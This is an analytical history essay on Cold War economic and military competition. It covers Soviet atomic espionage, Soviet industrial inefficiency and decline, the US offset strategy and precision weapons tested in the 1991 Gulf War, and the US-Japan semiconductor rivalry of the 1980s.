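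Spies at Los Alamos helped the Soviet Union build its atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come with the British team, passed on the principle of implosion and the amount of plutonium needed, and later a sketch of the bomb with its dimensions. Theodore Hall, a physicist not yet 20, independently supplied much of the same information. *Espionage During the Manhattan Project*, a chapter in a history of the American weapons programme, says this duplication was valuable because Soviet intelligence feared that the Americans were planting false designs. It reports a general belief that spying saved the Soviet Union three to five years, but says no one knows. The historian David Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies, which implies a saving of two or three years.

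Holloway's lower figure is more plausible because Fuchs and Hall mostly passed on results from Los Alamos, which accounted for 4% of the American cost. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium in a country ruined by war. Wellerstein cites estimates that about 600,000 people worked on the Soviet project, slightly more than on the American one. Stalin ordered an all-out effort on 20 August 1945, and the first Soviet test came four years later. The United States had needed only two and a half years from Roosevelt's approval of full-scale plants to its first test, although it had no design to copy.

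Hiroshima also revealed that the bomb worked, a fact no security system could have protected. In 1942 each American plant was a gamble on a weapon that might prove impossible. After August 1945 a government could spend heavily on a bomb without that doubt, and it knew that at least two materials would work. The Soviet Union concentrated first on plutonium and copied the Nagasaki design, while work on uranium continued more slowly. A follower therefore needed less spare capacity than the leader had, although it still needed a great deal.

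The United States kept its numerical lead in nuclear weapons long after losing its monopoly on them. It had about 170 bombs when the Soviet Union tested its first, and 1,169 by 1953. It also looked for another technical lead, starting with the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. In *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, Norris (2013) argues that the Soviet Union eventually matched each advance before the United States could make any lasting use of it.

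## Soviet heavy industry and American productivity in the Cold War

The Soviet Union kept up with the United States in the nuclear arms race, with an economy little more than half the size, by putting an unusually large share of its output into heavy industry and weapons. By the 1970s it was ahead of the United States on several common measures of power. But it gave up control of Eastern Europe in 1989 and broke apart at the end of 1991, which suggests that industrial mass does not decide every contest between great powers.

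### Where the Soviet Union led

Soviet governments were proud of their steel output. In January 1963 the state news agency Tass announced that the country had made 76.3 million tons in 1962, more than all six members of the European Common Market combined (NZPA-Reuter, *Russia Produced More Steel Than E.E.C*). *Technical Development of the Major Iron and Steel Industry* (Sbiryaev, 1973) gives 126 million tons for 1972. The table's American figures for 1980 and 1982 come from the Economic Policy Institute's *Crude steel production by country, 1980–2013*, and its other figures are the standard published totals.

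| Crude steel (million tons) | 1950 | 1962 | 1971 | 1972 | 1973 | 1974 | 1980 | 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 27 | 76 | 121 | 126 | 131 | 136 | 148 | 147 |
| United States | 88 | 89 | 109 | 121 | 137 | 132 | 101 | 68 |

The Soviet Union first made more steel than the United States in 1971. American mills regained the lead in the boom year of 1973 and then lost it permanently. By 1982 Soviet output was more than double the American figure, but mostly because American output had halved since 1973. A deep recession explains part of that fall. American manufacturers were also importing more steel, and their newer products needed less of it.

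The Soviet lead on CINC in the 1970s owed a lot to steel. It also reflected armed forces of about four million people, twice the American number. By American estimates, the Soviet Union also had about twice as many scientists and engineers in research as the United States, but CINC does not count them.

The rating most favourable to the Soviet Union came from Ray Cline, a former deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) who had moved to Georgetown University. According to Beckley, Cline's 1977 index made the Soviet Union twice as powerful as the United States. Fayal and Freire (2025), in *The Sino-American dispute for world hegemony*, explain the formula:

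power = (population and territory + economy + military) × (strategy + will)

The first bracket covers a country's resources. The second, strategy and will, is a judgement about how purposefully its government and people use them. In Cline's scores for 1978, the United States had 434 points for resources and the Soviet Union had 382. Cline then multiplied the American score by 0.7 and the Soviet score by 1.2 for strategy and will, which gave totals of 304 and 458. The Soviet lead of three to two therefore came entirely from his judgement of the second bracket. Cline was writing soon after the American defeat in Vietnam, and his index is better evidence of American pessimism at the time than of Soviet material strength.

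### What the totals hid

In 1980 the Soviet Union made 46% more steel than the United States with an economy about 55% as large, or more than two and a half times as much steel per dollar of output. A common comparison is that Soviet industry used twice the materials and energy of American industry to produce half the output, or four times as much per unit. That is probably too high for energy, because the Soviet Union as a whole used less energy than the United States. But the steel figures also suggest that Soviet industry was less efficient, and the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) would have treated this waste as added strength because it includes steel production and energy use.

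Many Soviet goods were also of poor quality. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) note in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* that low quality and bad maintenance made Soviet products wear out fast, so much of each year's output only replaced what had broken. Some goods that counted towards growth were useless from the start. They add that most economists suspect a Soviet-type economy growing at 3% a year was making no real progress.

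The gap was widest in computers. The Soviet Union made about 9,000 in 1985, when American firms sold seven million. For personal computers in 1987, Brooks and Wohlforth give figures of 51,000 for the Soviet Union and 8,668,000 for the United States. Soviet output had risen more than fivefold in two years, yet the gap had grown by over a million and a half machines. Soviet generals mainly feared that electronics would improve American weapons, and the Gulf War of 1991 bore out that fear.

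Having more scientists did not solve the problem. Foreign countries granted almost 11% fewer patents to Soviet scientists in 1985 than in 1981, even though research took a growing share of national income. Most of that research was military. Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from 1985, recalled that 20 billion of the 25 billion roubles spent on science went to the armed forces.

The Soviet Union spent 15 to 20% of its GDP on defence in the early 1980s, about three times the American share, and another 2% on foreign aid. It also supplied Eastern Europe with cheap oil and raw materials in exchange for goods that would have sold badly elsewhere. After paying for defence, it had output worth about 45% of American GDP left for everything else, compared with about 94% for the United States. Its population was also a sixth larger, so it had about two-fifths as much left per person as the United States.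 On Beckley's index, the United States was ahead by 3.6 to one even in 1970, when the Soviet economy was at its largest relative to the American one.

### Why more investment stopped working

In the 1950s the Soviet economy grew so fast that many Americans expected it to catch up. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, warned Congress in 1959 that the gap would be "dangerously narrowed" by 1970 if Soviet industry kept growing at 8 or 9% a year. In 1961 the Soviet Communist Party adopted an official programme that included overtaking the United States by the end of the decade.

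The Harvard economist Abram Bergson at first thought that growth might continue, because a dictatorship could force people to save and invest. By the mid-1960s he had seen the difficulty, as Trachtenberg (2018), in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War*, describes. Economists split growth into three parts:

growth of output = capital's share × growth of capital + labour's share × growth of labour + growth of productivity

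Suppose capital's share is one-third, labour's share is two-thirds, and the workforce grows by 1.5% a year, which adds one percentage point to growth. If productivity adds two points, output can grow by 5% a year when the stock of machines and buildings grows by 6%. If productivity stops improving, the capital stock has to grow by 12% a year to give the same result. A government can manage that only by investing a larger share of output every year, at the expense of consumers or the army. Once it stops raising the share, and with productivity still not improving, growth in both capital and output gradually falls towards 1.5%, the growth rate of the workforce.

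Soviet growth slowed even though investment rose from about 23% of output in the late 1950s to 27% in 1969. Estimates by the economists William Easterly and Stanley Fischer, which Trachtenberg reproduces, show productivity rising by 2.8% a year in the 1950s, 0.8% in the 1960s and 0.1% in the 1970s, then falling by 0.2% a year from 1980 to 1987. A factory with 100 lathes and 100 machinists gains little from another lathe, so a shortage of workers for the new machines may explain part of the slowdown. It is hard to tell how much was due to that shortage and how much to a failure to innovate.

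Soviet managers had good reasons not to innovate. Their bonuses depended mainly on meeting an output target. If a plant with a target of 1,000 pumps a year stopped for three months to introduce a better method, it would make only 750 and the manager would lose the bonus. If the method worked and the plant made 1,300 the next year, the planners would probably raise the target to 1,300, making the manager's job harder. Targets set in tons rewarded heavy products, which helps explain why Soviet industry needed so much steel. Since the state supplied the customers and kept failing plants open, a manager could make the same pump for 20 years without competitors taking the plant's customers or forcing it to close.

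The same habits had helped to defeat Germany, when Moscow wanted large numbers of one simple tank and could check the factories' work by counting. By the 1970s the economy had to develop thousands of new products whose quality planners could not judge by counting. The economist Gregory Grossman had argued in 1962 that central commands were becoming unsuited to such a complex economy. In 1965 the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, made a similar argument and called for giving factories more freedom, but the reforms that followed were limited.

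Secrecy kept the best technology away from civilian factories. Most Soviet electronics went to the armed forces, and Gorbachev's chief of staff, Valery Boldin, called defence "a completely closed sector". When Gorbachev tried to pass military innovations to civilian industry, he found that the military sector was not really efficient. It had succeeded by taking the best people and materials from the rest of the economy.

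The Soviet Union could also copy foreign technology, as it had copied the Nagasaki bomb, but copying works less well when the original keeps changing. Soviet engineers set out in the late 1960s to copy IBM's 1964 System/360 computers and produced the first machines in 1972, two years after IBM had announced their replacement. Joseph Berliner, an economist who studied Soviet innovation, pointed out in 1973 that technical knowledge spreads best through people, less well through products and worst through publications. The Soviet Union relied most on publications and least on people. Spies could not make up for this. Brooks and Wohlforth cite Vladimir Putin, a former KGB officer, who recalled that agents grew frustrated because Soviet industry could not use what they stole.

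Isolation put the Soviet Union at a greater disadvantage from the late 1970s, as developing new technology grew too costly and risky for many Western firms to do alone. In information technology and biotechnology, firms made an average of 6.5 new alliances a year between 1970 and 1975, and 271 a year between 1984 and 1987. Over 90% of such alliances in the 1980s were within North America, Western Europe and Japan. Companies also spread production across countries to get the best or cheapest parts, while the Soviet bloc had to make nearly everything itself. Brooks and Wohlforth stress that these changes went furthest in computers, aerospace and other industries that also supply armies. Western governments restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union, so it could not join in without their cooperation. It legalised foreign investment in 1987, but it also needed better relations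 with the West to get many of the benefits.

### What the CIA knew

After the Cold War, many Americans believed that the CIA had missed all this. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan claimed that it had put the Soviet economy at about three times its real size, and wanted to abolish the agency. Trachtenberg shows that most of the charge is wrong. The CIA publicly reported a sharp Soviet slowdown in January 1964. It first blamed military spending, but by 1967 it was pointing to productivity. In 1977 it forecast that growth would fall to between 2 and 3.5% a year in the 1980s. Moynihan said he had seen the crisis coming in 1979, but his economic figures that year were much like the CIA's.

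The CIA's estimates of the size of the Soviet economy are easier to criticise. In 1970 it estimated that Soviet output had been 51% of American output the year before. Its later revisions raised the ratio, which peaked at 57% for 1970 according to Brooks and Wohlforth, who note that even CIA economists thought this much too high. The ratio depends partly on which country's prices are used. Suppose the Soviet Union makes 120 tons of steel and 10 computers, and the United States makes 100 tons and 50 computers. Suppose also that a computer costs as much as a ton of steel in the United States and four times as much as a ton of steel in the Soviet Union. Soviet output is then 87% of American output at American prices and 53% at Soviet prices. The CIA took the geometric mean of the two results, which here would be 68%. Neither set of prices accounts for the lower quality of the Soviet computers.

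Angus Maddison, a leading historian of national accounts, called the CIA's estimates of Soviet growth the most reasonable available, although his own figures put the Soviet economy at only about 44% of the American one in 1970. The true ratio was probably below the CIA's, but by far less than a factor of three. An economy less than a fifth the size of America's would have had to spend nearly 30% of its output to match the American military budget, and the Soviet Union at least matched that budget while raising living standards for much of the period.

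Soviet leaders knew about the problem too. Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union from 1964 to 1982, discussed the country's economic failings at length with the party's Central Committee in 1972 and 1973. Yuri Andropov, his successor, is said to have trusted the CIA's figures more than Soviet ones. But the leadership could not fix the economy without giving up central planning, and with it much of the party's power.

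### Did decline force the retreat?

Brooks and Wohlforth argue that economic decline left Soviet leaders with little choice but to end the Cold War. In the decade before Gorbachev took office, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one. At that rate, the ratio between two economies changes by about 22% in 20 years. Britain fell behind Germany at a similar rate before 1914, and responded by cutting its commitments and improving relations with its rivals. The Soviet Union was in a worse position because it had never come close to the American level and had a much heavier military burden. Nearly all the other large advanced economies were also American allies, so most of any share of world output it lost went to its opponents.

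Before retreating, Gorbachev raised military spending in his first five-year plan and tried to end the war in Afghanistan by escalating it. He seems to have expected faster growth to pay for both. The table shows what happened, using figures that Brooks and Wohlforth collected.

| | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output (%) | 4.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | −12 | −13 |
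| Budget deficit (% of GDP) | 2.4 | 6.2 | 8.8 | 11 | 14 | 20 |

A good harvest accounts for the growth in 1986. By 1988 the plan had clearly failed. In December of that year, Gorbachev announced that he would cut the armed forces by half a million troops without waiting for the West to do the same. In 1989 he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall.

Other scholars give more weight to ideas. Some describe how Soviet intellectuals, many with contacts in the West, offered Gorbachev the new idea that the country would be safer if it threatened its neighbours less. Others believe that the leaders' view of their country's identity had changed, so that they wanted to join the liberal West rather than oppose it. On either account, decline made some change likely but did not determine what the change would be.

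Brooks and Wohlforth test whether ideas drove the Soviet retreat from the Cold War by looking at officials who disliked Gorbachev's ideas. If ideas had driven it, these officials should have wanted to carry on the Cold War, but most accepted that the country could not afford to. Marshal Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister, who joined the attempted coup against Gorbachev in 1991, later said that "we simply lacked the power" to oppose the NATO countries. Igor Belousov, who oversaw military industry, told colleagues during arms talks that they could accept a two-to-one disadvantage, or worse, because the economy was nearly broken. Oleg Baklanov, the party secretary for the defence industry, did oppose the retreat and claimed that the military took less than 12% of output, though he later conceded that it might have been 15%.

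This is strong evidence that the pressure was real, since these men had every reason to blame Gorbachev and not the economy, but it is weaker evidence that the pressure determined his policy. Output was still growing slowly when he announced the troop cuts, and it collapsed only in 1990, after his reforms had weakened central planning without creating working markets. His choices therefore caused some of the economic pressure of 1989–91. A government willing to keep living standards low could perhaps have held on for years, as North Korea's has done with a far poorer economy.

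The timing is also a problem for Brooks and Wohlforth's argument. The historian Mark Kramer found that the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, was already worrying about Soviet decline in 1980, but he thinks none of Gorbachev's predecessors would have liberalised as Gorbachev did. Trachtenberg (2014), in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, replies that the retreat began before Gorbachev. In December 1981, the independent trade union Solidarity was threatening communist rule in Poland. Andropov told the Politburo that Soviet troops would not go in even if Solidarity took power, partly because Western sanctions would hurt the Soviet economy, and no one objected. Trachtenberg concludes that Brooks and Wohlforth did not take their argument far enough, because Soviet leaders had known about the economic problem since the late 1960s and it may have restrained them all along.

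The Polish evidence is impressive, but the Polish government imposed martial law three days later, so Moscow never had to accept a Solidarity government. Many of the same Soviet leaders had invaded Afghanistan two years earlier, when the economy was already in trouble. Economic decline explains well why Soviet leaders in the 1980s wanted a cheaper foreign policy. It is a much weaker explanation for why Gorbachev gave up all of Eastern Europe within a few months without using force, a decision in which his own beliefs probably mattered a great deal.

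### Allies and nuclear weapons

The Soviet Union led the United States in industrial mass only on narrow measures that leave out allies. By CIA estimates that Trachtenberg cites, the United States and its allies produced three times as much as the Soviet Union and its allies in 1960, and the ratio was about the same in 1970 and 1980. They also led in steel, where the United States and Japan alone made 213 million tons in 1980, compared with the Soviet Union's 148 million. As in the Second World War, the side with the larger total economy won, so the Cold War is not evidence that a more productive economy beats a larger one.

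The United States also had more capacity in reserve. An article published in Air & Space Forces Magazine during the Cold War argued that the Soviet Union had reached military parity only because the United States had chosen not to compete hard for about 15 years. It also claimed that Soviet officials knew they could not match American industry if it mobilised. The defence shares support this, because the United States could have doubled its military spending and still spent a smaller share of its output on defence than the Soviet Union did.

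Nuclear weapons are the other complication. The Soviet Union survived the war against Germany because it could replace more than 20,000 tanks a year. Once both superpowers had large nuclear arsenals, neither could expect to fight a long war of attrition, so the ability to replace tanks was worth much less. Their rivalry became a peacetime contest of more than 40 years, long enough for small differences in growth to add up and for a heavy defence burden to do lasting damage. Brooks and Wohlforth point out that nuclear weapons also gave the Soviet Union a margin of security that made retreat easier to accept. Without them, its leaders might have been more tempted to fight while they still had the larger army, as some historians think Germany's leaders did in 1914 because they feared Russia's growth.

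## American precision weapons against Soviet numbers

The Soviet army in Europe stayed large while the economy behind it slowed. In 1977, the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies had about three times as many tanks, artillery pieces and armoured personnel carriers as the American side, according to *Perry on Precision Strike* (Perry, 1997). William Perry ran weapons research at the Pentagon from that year until 1981. NATO had planned to make up the difference with short-range nuclear weapons, but by 1977 the Soviet Union could answer a nuclear strike in Germany with one on the United States. *Transformation and Transition* (Van Atta, Cook and colleagues, 2003) adds that European governments were unlikely to authorise nuclear weapons early enough to save the front line.

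Perry and the defence secretary, Harold Brown, decided to offset the Soviet numbers with better technology, and their plan became known as the offset strategy. It had three parts: sensors that could find targets far behind the front, stealth aircraft that could get past Soviet air defences, and guided weapons that would hit what the sensors found. All three depended on microelectronics, where the United States had a long lead. Perry told Congress in 1978 that with these technologies the United States could deter a war without competing "tank for tank, missile for missile".

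Under Lanchester's square law, a side outnumbered three to one needs units nine times as good as the enemy's. The offset strategy could reduce that requirement. Soviet doctrine called for attacking in waves, with fresh divisions following the first to the front. If long-range weapons destroyed half of the total force before it reached the front, the odds there would fall to 1.5 to one, and NATO's units would need to be only 2.25 times as good.

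Stealth gave aircraft the protection that distance gave missiles. Radar detection range varies with the fourth root of how strongly an aircraft reflects the signal, so designers have to cut the reflection by a factor of 10,000 to cut the range to a tenth. Van Atta and colleagues recount that the Air Force saw little use for the resulting aircraft, which was slow, clumsy and restricted to flying at night. Perry pushed through what became the F-117 anyway, on a schedule that skipped the usual prototype stage and allowed four years to the first operational aircraft.

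### Assault Breaker

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a project called Assault Breaker in 1978 to test the idea of hitting tanks deep behind the front. An aircraft well behind NATO's lines would use radar to find a tank column and send the data to a ground station, where a commander would decide whether to attack. A missile would fly towards the column while the radar tracked both and corrected the missile's course. Above the tanks, the missile would release submunitions, small weapons that each searched for a tank and struck its thin top armour.

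The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, counted 11 steps that all had to work for Assault Breaker to succeed (*Decisions To Be Made In Charting Future Of DOD's Assault Breaker*, 1981). If each step had a 95% chance of success, the sequence would work 57% of the time (0.95¹¹). The services' early estimate for a minimum system was $5.3 billion, including five radars. Some Pentagon analysts thought the system would need many more radars, and the Soviet air force would have had good reason to hunt for the aircraft carrying them.

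Assault Breaker's test results were mixed. *Technology Issues*, a chapter of a 1987 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, lists 14 flights. Every missile launched successfully, but everything being tested worked in only three flights, and no flight tested the full sequence. The best result came in the last test, in late 1982, when five submunitions hit five tanks, one each. The tanks were stationary, and a ground radar replaced the airborne one. Assault Breaker was never tested against a moving tank, although it was built to attack moving columns. The weather was clear, the desert background made tanks easy to pick out, and in some tests of such weapons the engineers had artificially heated the targets.

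The Army and Air Force never fielded Assault Breaker as a single system, but developed its pieces separately. The Army did not want its missiles to depend on an Air Force radar that might be busy elsewhere. The Army also had tanks to pay for, and the Air Force had fighters. The radar work led to JSTARS, a converted airliner that tracks vehicles on the ground, and the missile work led to the Army's ATACMS, which at first carried unguided bomblets.

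### How many shots one guided weapon replaces

If each shot has a probability p of hitting, the chance that n independent shots all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 90% chance of at least one hit, this has to be no more than 0.1, which gives:

n = ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − p), rounded up

Cluster bombs scattered about one bomblet per 20 square metres. *Technology Issues* estimates that the area where a bomblet could disable a tank was as small as one square metre, so a tank under the pattern had about a 5% chance of a disabling hit. The comparison assumes a 50% chance for a guided submunition. The last two columns use the chapter's estimates of $20,000 for a 1,000-pound load of bomblets and $50,000 for a guided submunition weighing about 50 pounds.

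| | Chance per shot | Shots for a 90% chance | Weight (pounds) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load of unguided bomblets | 5% | 45 | 45,000 | $900,000 |
| Guided submunition | 50% | 4 | 200 | $200,000 |

Guidance saves some money on munitions, but it saves far more on the aircraft and missiles needed to carry them. The saving on munitions disappears if fog, foliage or decoys cut the guided weapon's chance to 10%, because it then takes 22 shots and $1.1 million, more than the bomblets cost. The formula also assumes that each shot succeeds or fails independently. Smoke that blinds one infrared sensor will probably blind the next one too, so firing more of them will not help much.

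A similar comparison for bombing is popular in Washington. Project on Defense Alternatives, a research group, estimates that hitting a target of 6,000 square feet took 9,000 2,000-pound bombs in the Second World War and 176 in Vietnam. In 1991 it took 30 unguided bombs or one laser-guided bomb. CSBA (2015), a defence think tank, also gives 9,000 and 176, but its figures imply bombs of 250 and 500 pounds, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. If these are the numbers of bombs needed for a 90% chance of a hit, each bomb in the 1940s had about one chance in 3,900 of hitting, and each unguided bomb in 1991 about one in 13. Most of the improvement therefore came before guidance, presumably from better aiming equipment in the aircraft.

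### Ogarkov's warning

The Soviet general staff took American guided weapons seriously. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, its chief from 1977 to 1984, argued that computers, sensors and long-range missiles were revolutionizing warfare. In a newspaper interview in May 1984, he said such weapons could make conventional forces at least ten times as destructive, bringing their effect close to that of weapons of mass destruction. If he was right, the tank columns that gave the Soviet Union its advantage would become a mass of targets. Ogarkov did not see nuclear weapons as an answer, because he thought a nuclear war would be too destructive to serve any political purpose.

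Ogarkov wanted the Soviet Union to build the same kind of weapons, which Soviet writers called reconnaissance-strike complexes. The country already made good guided missiles, and Egyptian and Syrian troops had used them to destroy many Israeli tanks and aircraft in 1973. But an operator steered the anti-tank missiles by hand, and the anti-aircraft missiles relied on large ground radars. A submunition that found its own target needed a sensor and a computer small enough to fit inside it and cheap enough to use only once.

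Soviet laboratories could probably have made a few precision weapons by picking the best chips from each batch. But stopping whole divisions would have taken many thousands of them, and Soviet industry was bad at mass-producing reliable electronics and was still copying Western computers years late. Older chips also usually need more space and power, which are scarcer in a missile than in an office.

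The American journalist Leslie Gelb later recalled that in 1983 Ogarkov said the Soviet Union could not catch up in modern weapons without an economic revolution, and wondered whether that was possible without a political one. The leadership removed Ogarkov as chief of staff in September 1984, for reasons historians still dispute, but he repeated his military argument in a book the next year.

His warnings are good evidence that the offset strategy worried Soviet commanders, as a deterrent must, but weaker evidence that the weapons would have worked. A general who wants money for new technology has good reason to accept the enemy's claims about its own, and the Assault Breaker tests did not support a claim of a tenfold increase on any measure. According to *The Cold War Computer Arms Race* (Leese, 2023), the United States under President Ronald Reagan also encouraged such fears by openly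 demonstrating what its computerised weapons could do.

### The Gulf War of 1991

The first large test came against Iraq, which had invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Iraq was not a great power. It had about 18 million people, and an international embargo prevented it from replacing its weapons, most of which it had bought from the Soviet Union. The American-led coalition had five months to assemble its forces in Saudi Arabia, almost undisturbed. It bombed Iraqi forces for nearly six weeks from 17 January 1991, then drove them from Kuwait in a 100-hour ground war.

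Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, counts 240 deaths among 795,000 coalition troops in the 1991 Gulf War, fewer than one in 3,000. The Israelis lost soldiers at more than ten times that rate in their quick victory of 1967. American Heritage puts American losses at 147 killed in action and 467 wounded. No one knows how many Iraqi soldiers died, but most estimates are in the tens of thousands. The American VII Corps, which did much of the heaviest fighting, destroyed as many as 1,350 tanks and lost at most 36 armoured vehicles of all kinds to enemy fire.

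Guided weapons made up only about 8% of the bombs and missiles that coalition aircraft used in the Gulf War, and less than 4% of those aimed at Iraqi ground troops. Television coverage had made their role look much larger. B-52s alone dropped 72,000 bombs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), GAO calculated that each target destroyed took an average of 0.8 to 43.9 tons of guided munitions, plus 6.7 to 152.6 tons of unguided ones, depending on the type of target. Clouds, smoke, dust and humidity interfered with targeting sensors. GAO judged that many of the manufacturers' and the Pentagon's claims about the F-117 and laser-guided bombs were overstated or impossible to verify.

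Perry had already dismissed an earlier version of GAO's study, arguing that the number of targets destroyed matters, not the number of bombs dropped. That is a fair reply to the claim that unguided bombs mattered more because there were more of them, but it doesn't explain the per-target figures, which are hard to reconcile with the idea of one bomb for each target. Perry also argued that guided bombs spared civilians and exposed fewer aircrews to danger, benefits that tonnages don't measure.

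### Technology and skill

Stephen Biddle, then at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, set out to explain why so few coalition soldiers died in the 1991 Gulf War. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, had lost less than 24% of its tanks. This counts against the usual explanation that air power had wrecked the Iraqi army before the ground war began. At least 600 of the surviving tanks resisted the ground attack, more than the whole German army had in Normandy in July 1944.

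Better American tanks do not explain the result either. The Marines mostly drove 1960s tanks, without the thermal sights or special armour of the Army's new M1A1, yet lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's training centre in California, units with M1A1s almost always lost mock battles to a well-practised force equipped to simulate Soviet T-72s. A gap in skill alone does not explain the result, because earlier armies had faced opponents about as unskilled as the Iraqis and lost far more men.

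Biddle's explanation is that advanced technology makes mistakes more damaging. The evidence comes largely from 73 Easting, a battle fought in a sandstorm on 26 February, which researchers reconstructed minute by minute. An American cavalry regiment attacked a larger Republican Guard force in prepared positions, destroying 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and losing one to enemy fire. The Iraqis had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground, which marked their positions without stopping a shell. Their outposts also failed to warn them, so many crews were sheltering from what they thought was another air raid when the Americans opened fire.

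Researchers then refought the battle on a computer, changing a few conditions at a time. The American force had 68 armoured vehicles.

| Iraqi mistakes | American force | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| No warning and poor positions | As in the real battle | 2 |
| Poor positions only | As in the real battle | About 2 |
| No warning only | As in the real battle | 5 |
| Neither | As in the real battle | Almost 50 |
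| No warning and poor positions | No thermal sights | 16 |
| Poor positions only | No thermal sights | 39 |
| No warning and poor positions | No thermal sights or air supremacy | 40 |
| No warning and poor positions | Strung out by poor handling | More than 25 |

If the two mistakes had separate effects, the Americans should have lost about three more vehicles than in the real battle when both were corrected, but they lost nearly 50. Thermal sights worked through the sandstorm but could not detect a tank hidden below ground. Warned crews in properly dug positions would have stayed out of sight until the Americans were close and then fought on much more equal terms.

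Biddle concludes that new technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but changes little between two skilled ones, and he warns the United States against cutting training to pay for new weapons. The simulations support his claim about unskilled armies better than his claim about skilled ones. They cover one battle on flat desert, and a model can only reproduce the effects its designers put in. They also show that a single serious mistake by the other side was enough for the better-equipped side to win almost without loss. Few armies avoid every serious mistake, so even a skilled one might suffer badly against such weapons.

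The Soviet army would probably have avoided the worst Iraqi errors, but it planned to attack, and tanks advancing along a road cannot dig in. In that respect it would have been more exposed than the Republican Guard. However, it would have fought under Europe's clouds and among its forests and towns, with strong air defences, aircraft attacking NATO's airfields, and nuclear weapons in reserve. It would also have fought in far larger numbers. Perry notes that Iraq had about as many troops as the coalition, not three times as many. Rochlin and Demchak report that critics complained the Gulf War looked more like a training exercise after the first few days.

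The United States never tested the offset strategy against the Soviet Union, which broke up ten months after the Gulf War ended. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, it is unclear whether the strategy would have stopped a Warsaw Pact attack. NATO would also have had to keep finding and firing at targets after the first few days, and its guided weapons were expensive and slow to replace, unlike the cheap guided drones used in Ukraine. The Gulf War ended before the coalition ran short of guided weapons.

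## Japan and the United States in semiconductors

Guided weapons use semiconductors, the silicon chips that store data and do calculations. In 1986 Japan passed the United States as the largest seller of chips, and many Americans expected it to take over the computer industry next and then lead the world economy. Japan did neither, and by 1993 American firms were selling the most chips again. From the mid-1990s the American economy grew faster than Japan's.

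### How Japan took over memory chips

The two industries competed hardest over dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold the data a computer is working on. Buyers could swap one firm's DRAM for another's, so they chose on price and reliability. A new generation with four times the capacity came out about every three years, and a firm that was six months late could lose the market.

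| Share of world sales (%) | 1975 | 1986 | 1988 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chips: United States | 60 | 45 | 37 | 40 |
| All chips: Japan | 20 | 45 | 51 | 40 |
| DRAM: United States | Nearly 100 | 20 | – | 20 |
| DRAM: Japan | – | 75 | – | 45 |
| DRAM: South Korea | – | – | – | 30 |

The 1975 figures and the 1986 figures for all chips come from the Defense Science Board's *Defense Semiconductor Dependency* (1987), a report by a panel that advises the Pentagon. Irwin (1996), in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, gives the 1986 figures for DRAM, and the rest are rounded industry estimates. (The board put the American share of DRAM below 5%, but it seems to have counted only the newest generation.)

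Japan's lead in all chips was less secure than it appears in the table. The 1986 figures leave out firms such as IBM, which made chips only for their own products. With those firms included, the United States was still ahead by 50% to 39%. The yen also nearly doubled against the dollar between 1985 and 1988, which made Japanese sales look larger in dollars.

Japanese firms gained most of their market share during recessions. American firms cut investment in the slump of 1974–75 and could not meet demand when it recovered, so by 1979 Japan had 40% of the market for 16K chips, which stored about 16,000 bits. The same happened with 64K chips in the slump of 1981–82, and Japan took 70% of that market. Between 1978 and 1985, Japanese firms spent about 28% of their sales on plant and equipment, while American firms spent 16%.

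They could afford this because they belonged to large industrial groups, which had their own banks and used income from other businesses to cover the losses. Most American chipmakers sold little besides chips. The Japanese government also put $200 million into joint research between 1976 and 1979, which Irwin considers modest. American firms accused their Japanese rivals of dumping, or selling below cost. But once a chip plant is paid for, each extra chip costs very little to make, so even a firm with no plan to ruin its competitors will keep producing when prices collapse. Fifteen American firms made 4K chips in the mid-1970s, but by 1986 only two still made DRAM for sale to others.

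### Failure rates and yields

Japanese chips were also more reliable. In March 1980 Richard Anderson, a manager at the computer maker Hewlett-Packard, reported on 16K chips from three Japanese and three American suppliers. None of the Japanese chips failed on delivery, compared with 0.11 to 0.19% of the American ones. In use, 0.010 to 0.019% of the Japanese chips failed per 1,000 hours, compared with 0.059 to 0.267% of the American ones. According to Irwin, American producers angrily denied the gap at first but later admitted it, and buyers moved long-term contracts to Japan.

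Japanese factories also wasted less. Chipmakers print many chips on one wafer of silicon, and the yield is the proportion that work:

cost per good chip = cost of the wafer ÷ (chips per wafer × yield)

By common estimates, yields in 1986 were about 75% in Japan and 60% in the United States. If a wafer with 200 chips costs $300 to process, each working chip costs $2.00 at the Japanese yield and $2.50 at the American yield. Japan therefore got 25% more working chips from the same number of wafers, so its higher productivity directly increased its volume.

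### The Defense Science Board's warning

The board feared that the decline would undermine the offset strategy against the Soviet Union. It believed a country could lead in chips only if its firms made them in high volume for commercial customers. The Pentagon bought less than 10% of the world's chips by value, so its orders alone could not sustain the industry. If trends continued, the board expected American forces to depend on foreign technology within a decade.

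The American military's dependence on foreign chips was still modest in 1987. In ten Air Force space systems, about 3% of the chip types were foreign. But some foreign parts were hard to replace. One air-to-air missile contained 16 foreign parts, and losing them would have stopped production for up to 18 months. Cray's supercomputers, which American intelligence agencies relied on, used Japanese chips for all their memory.

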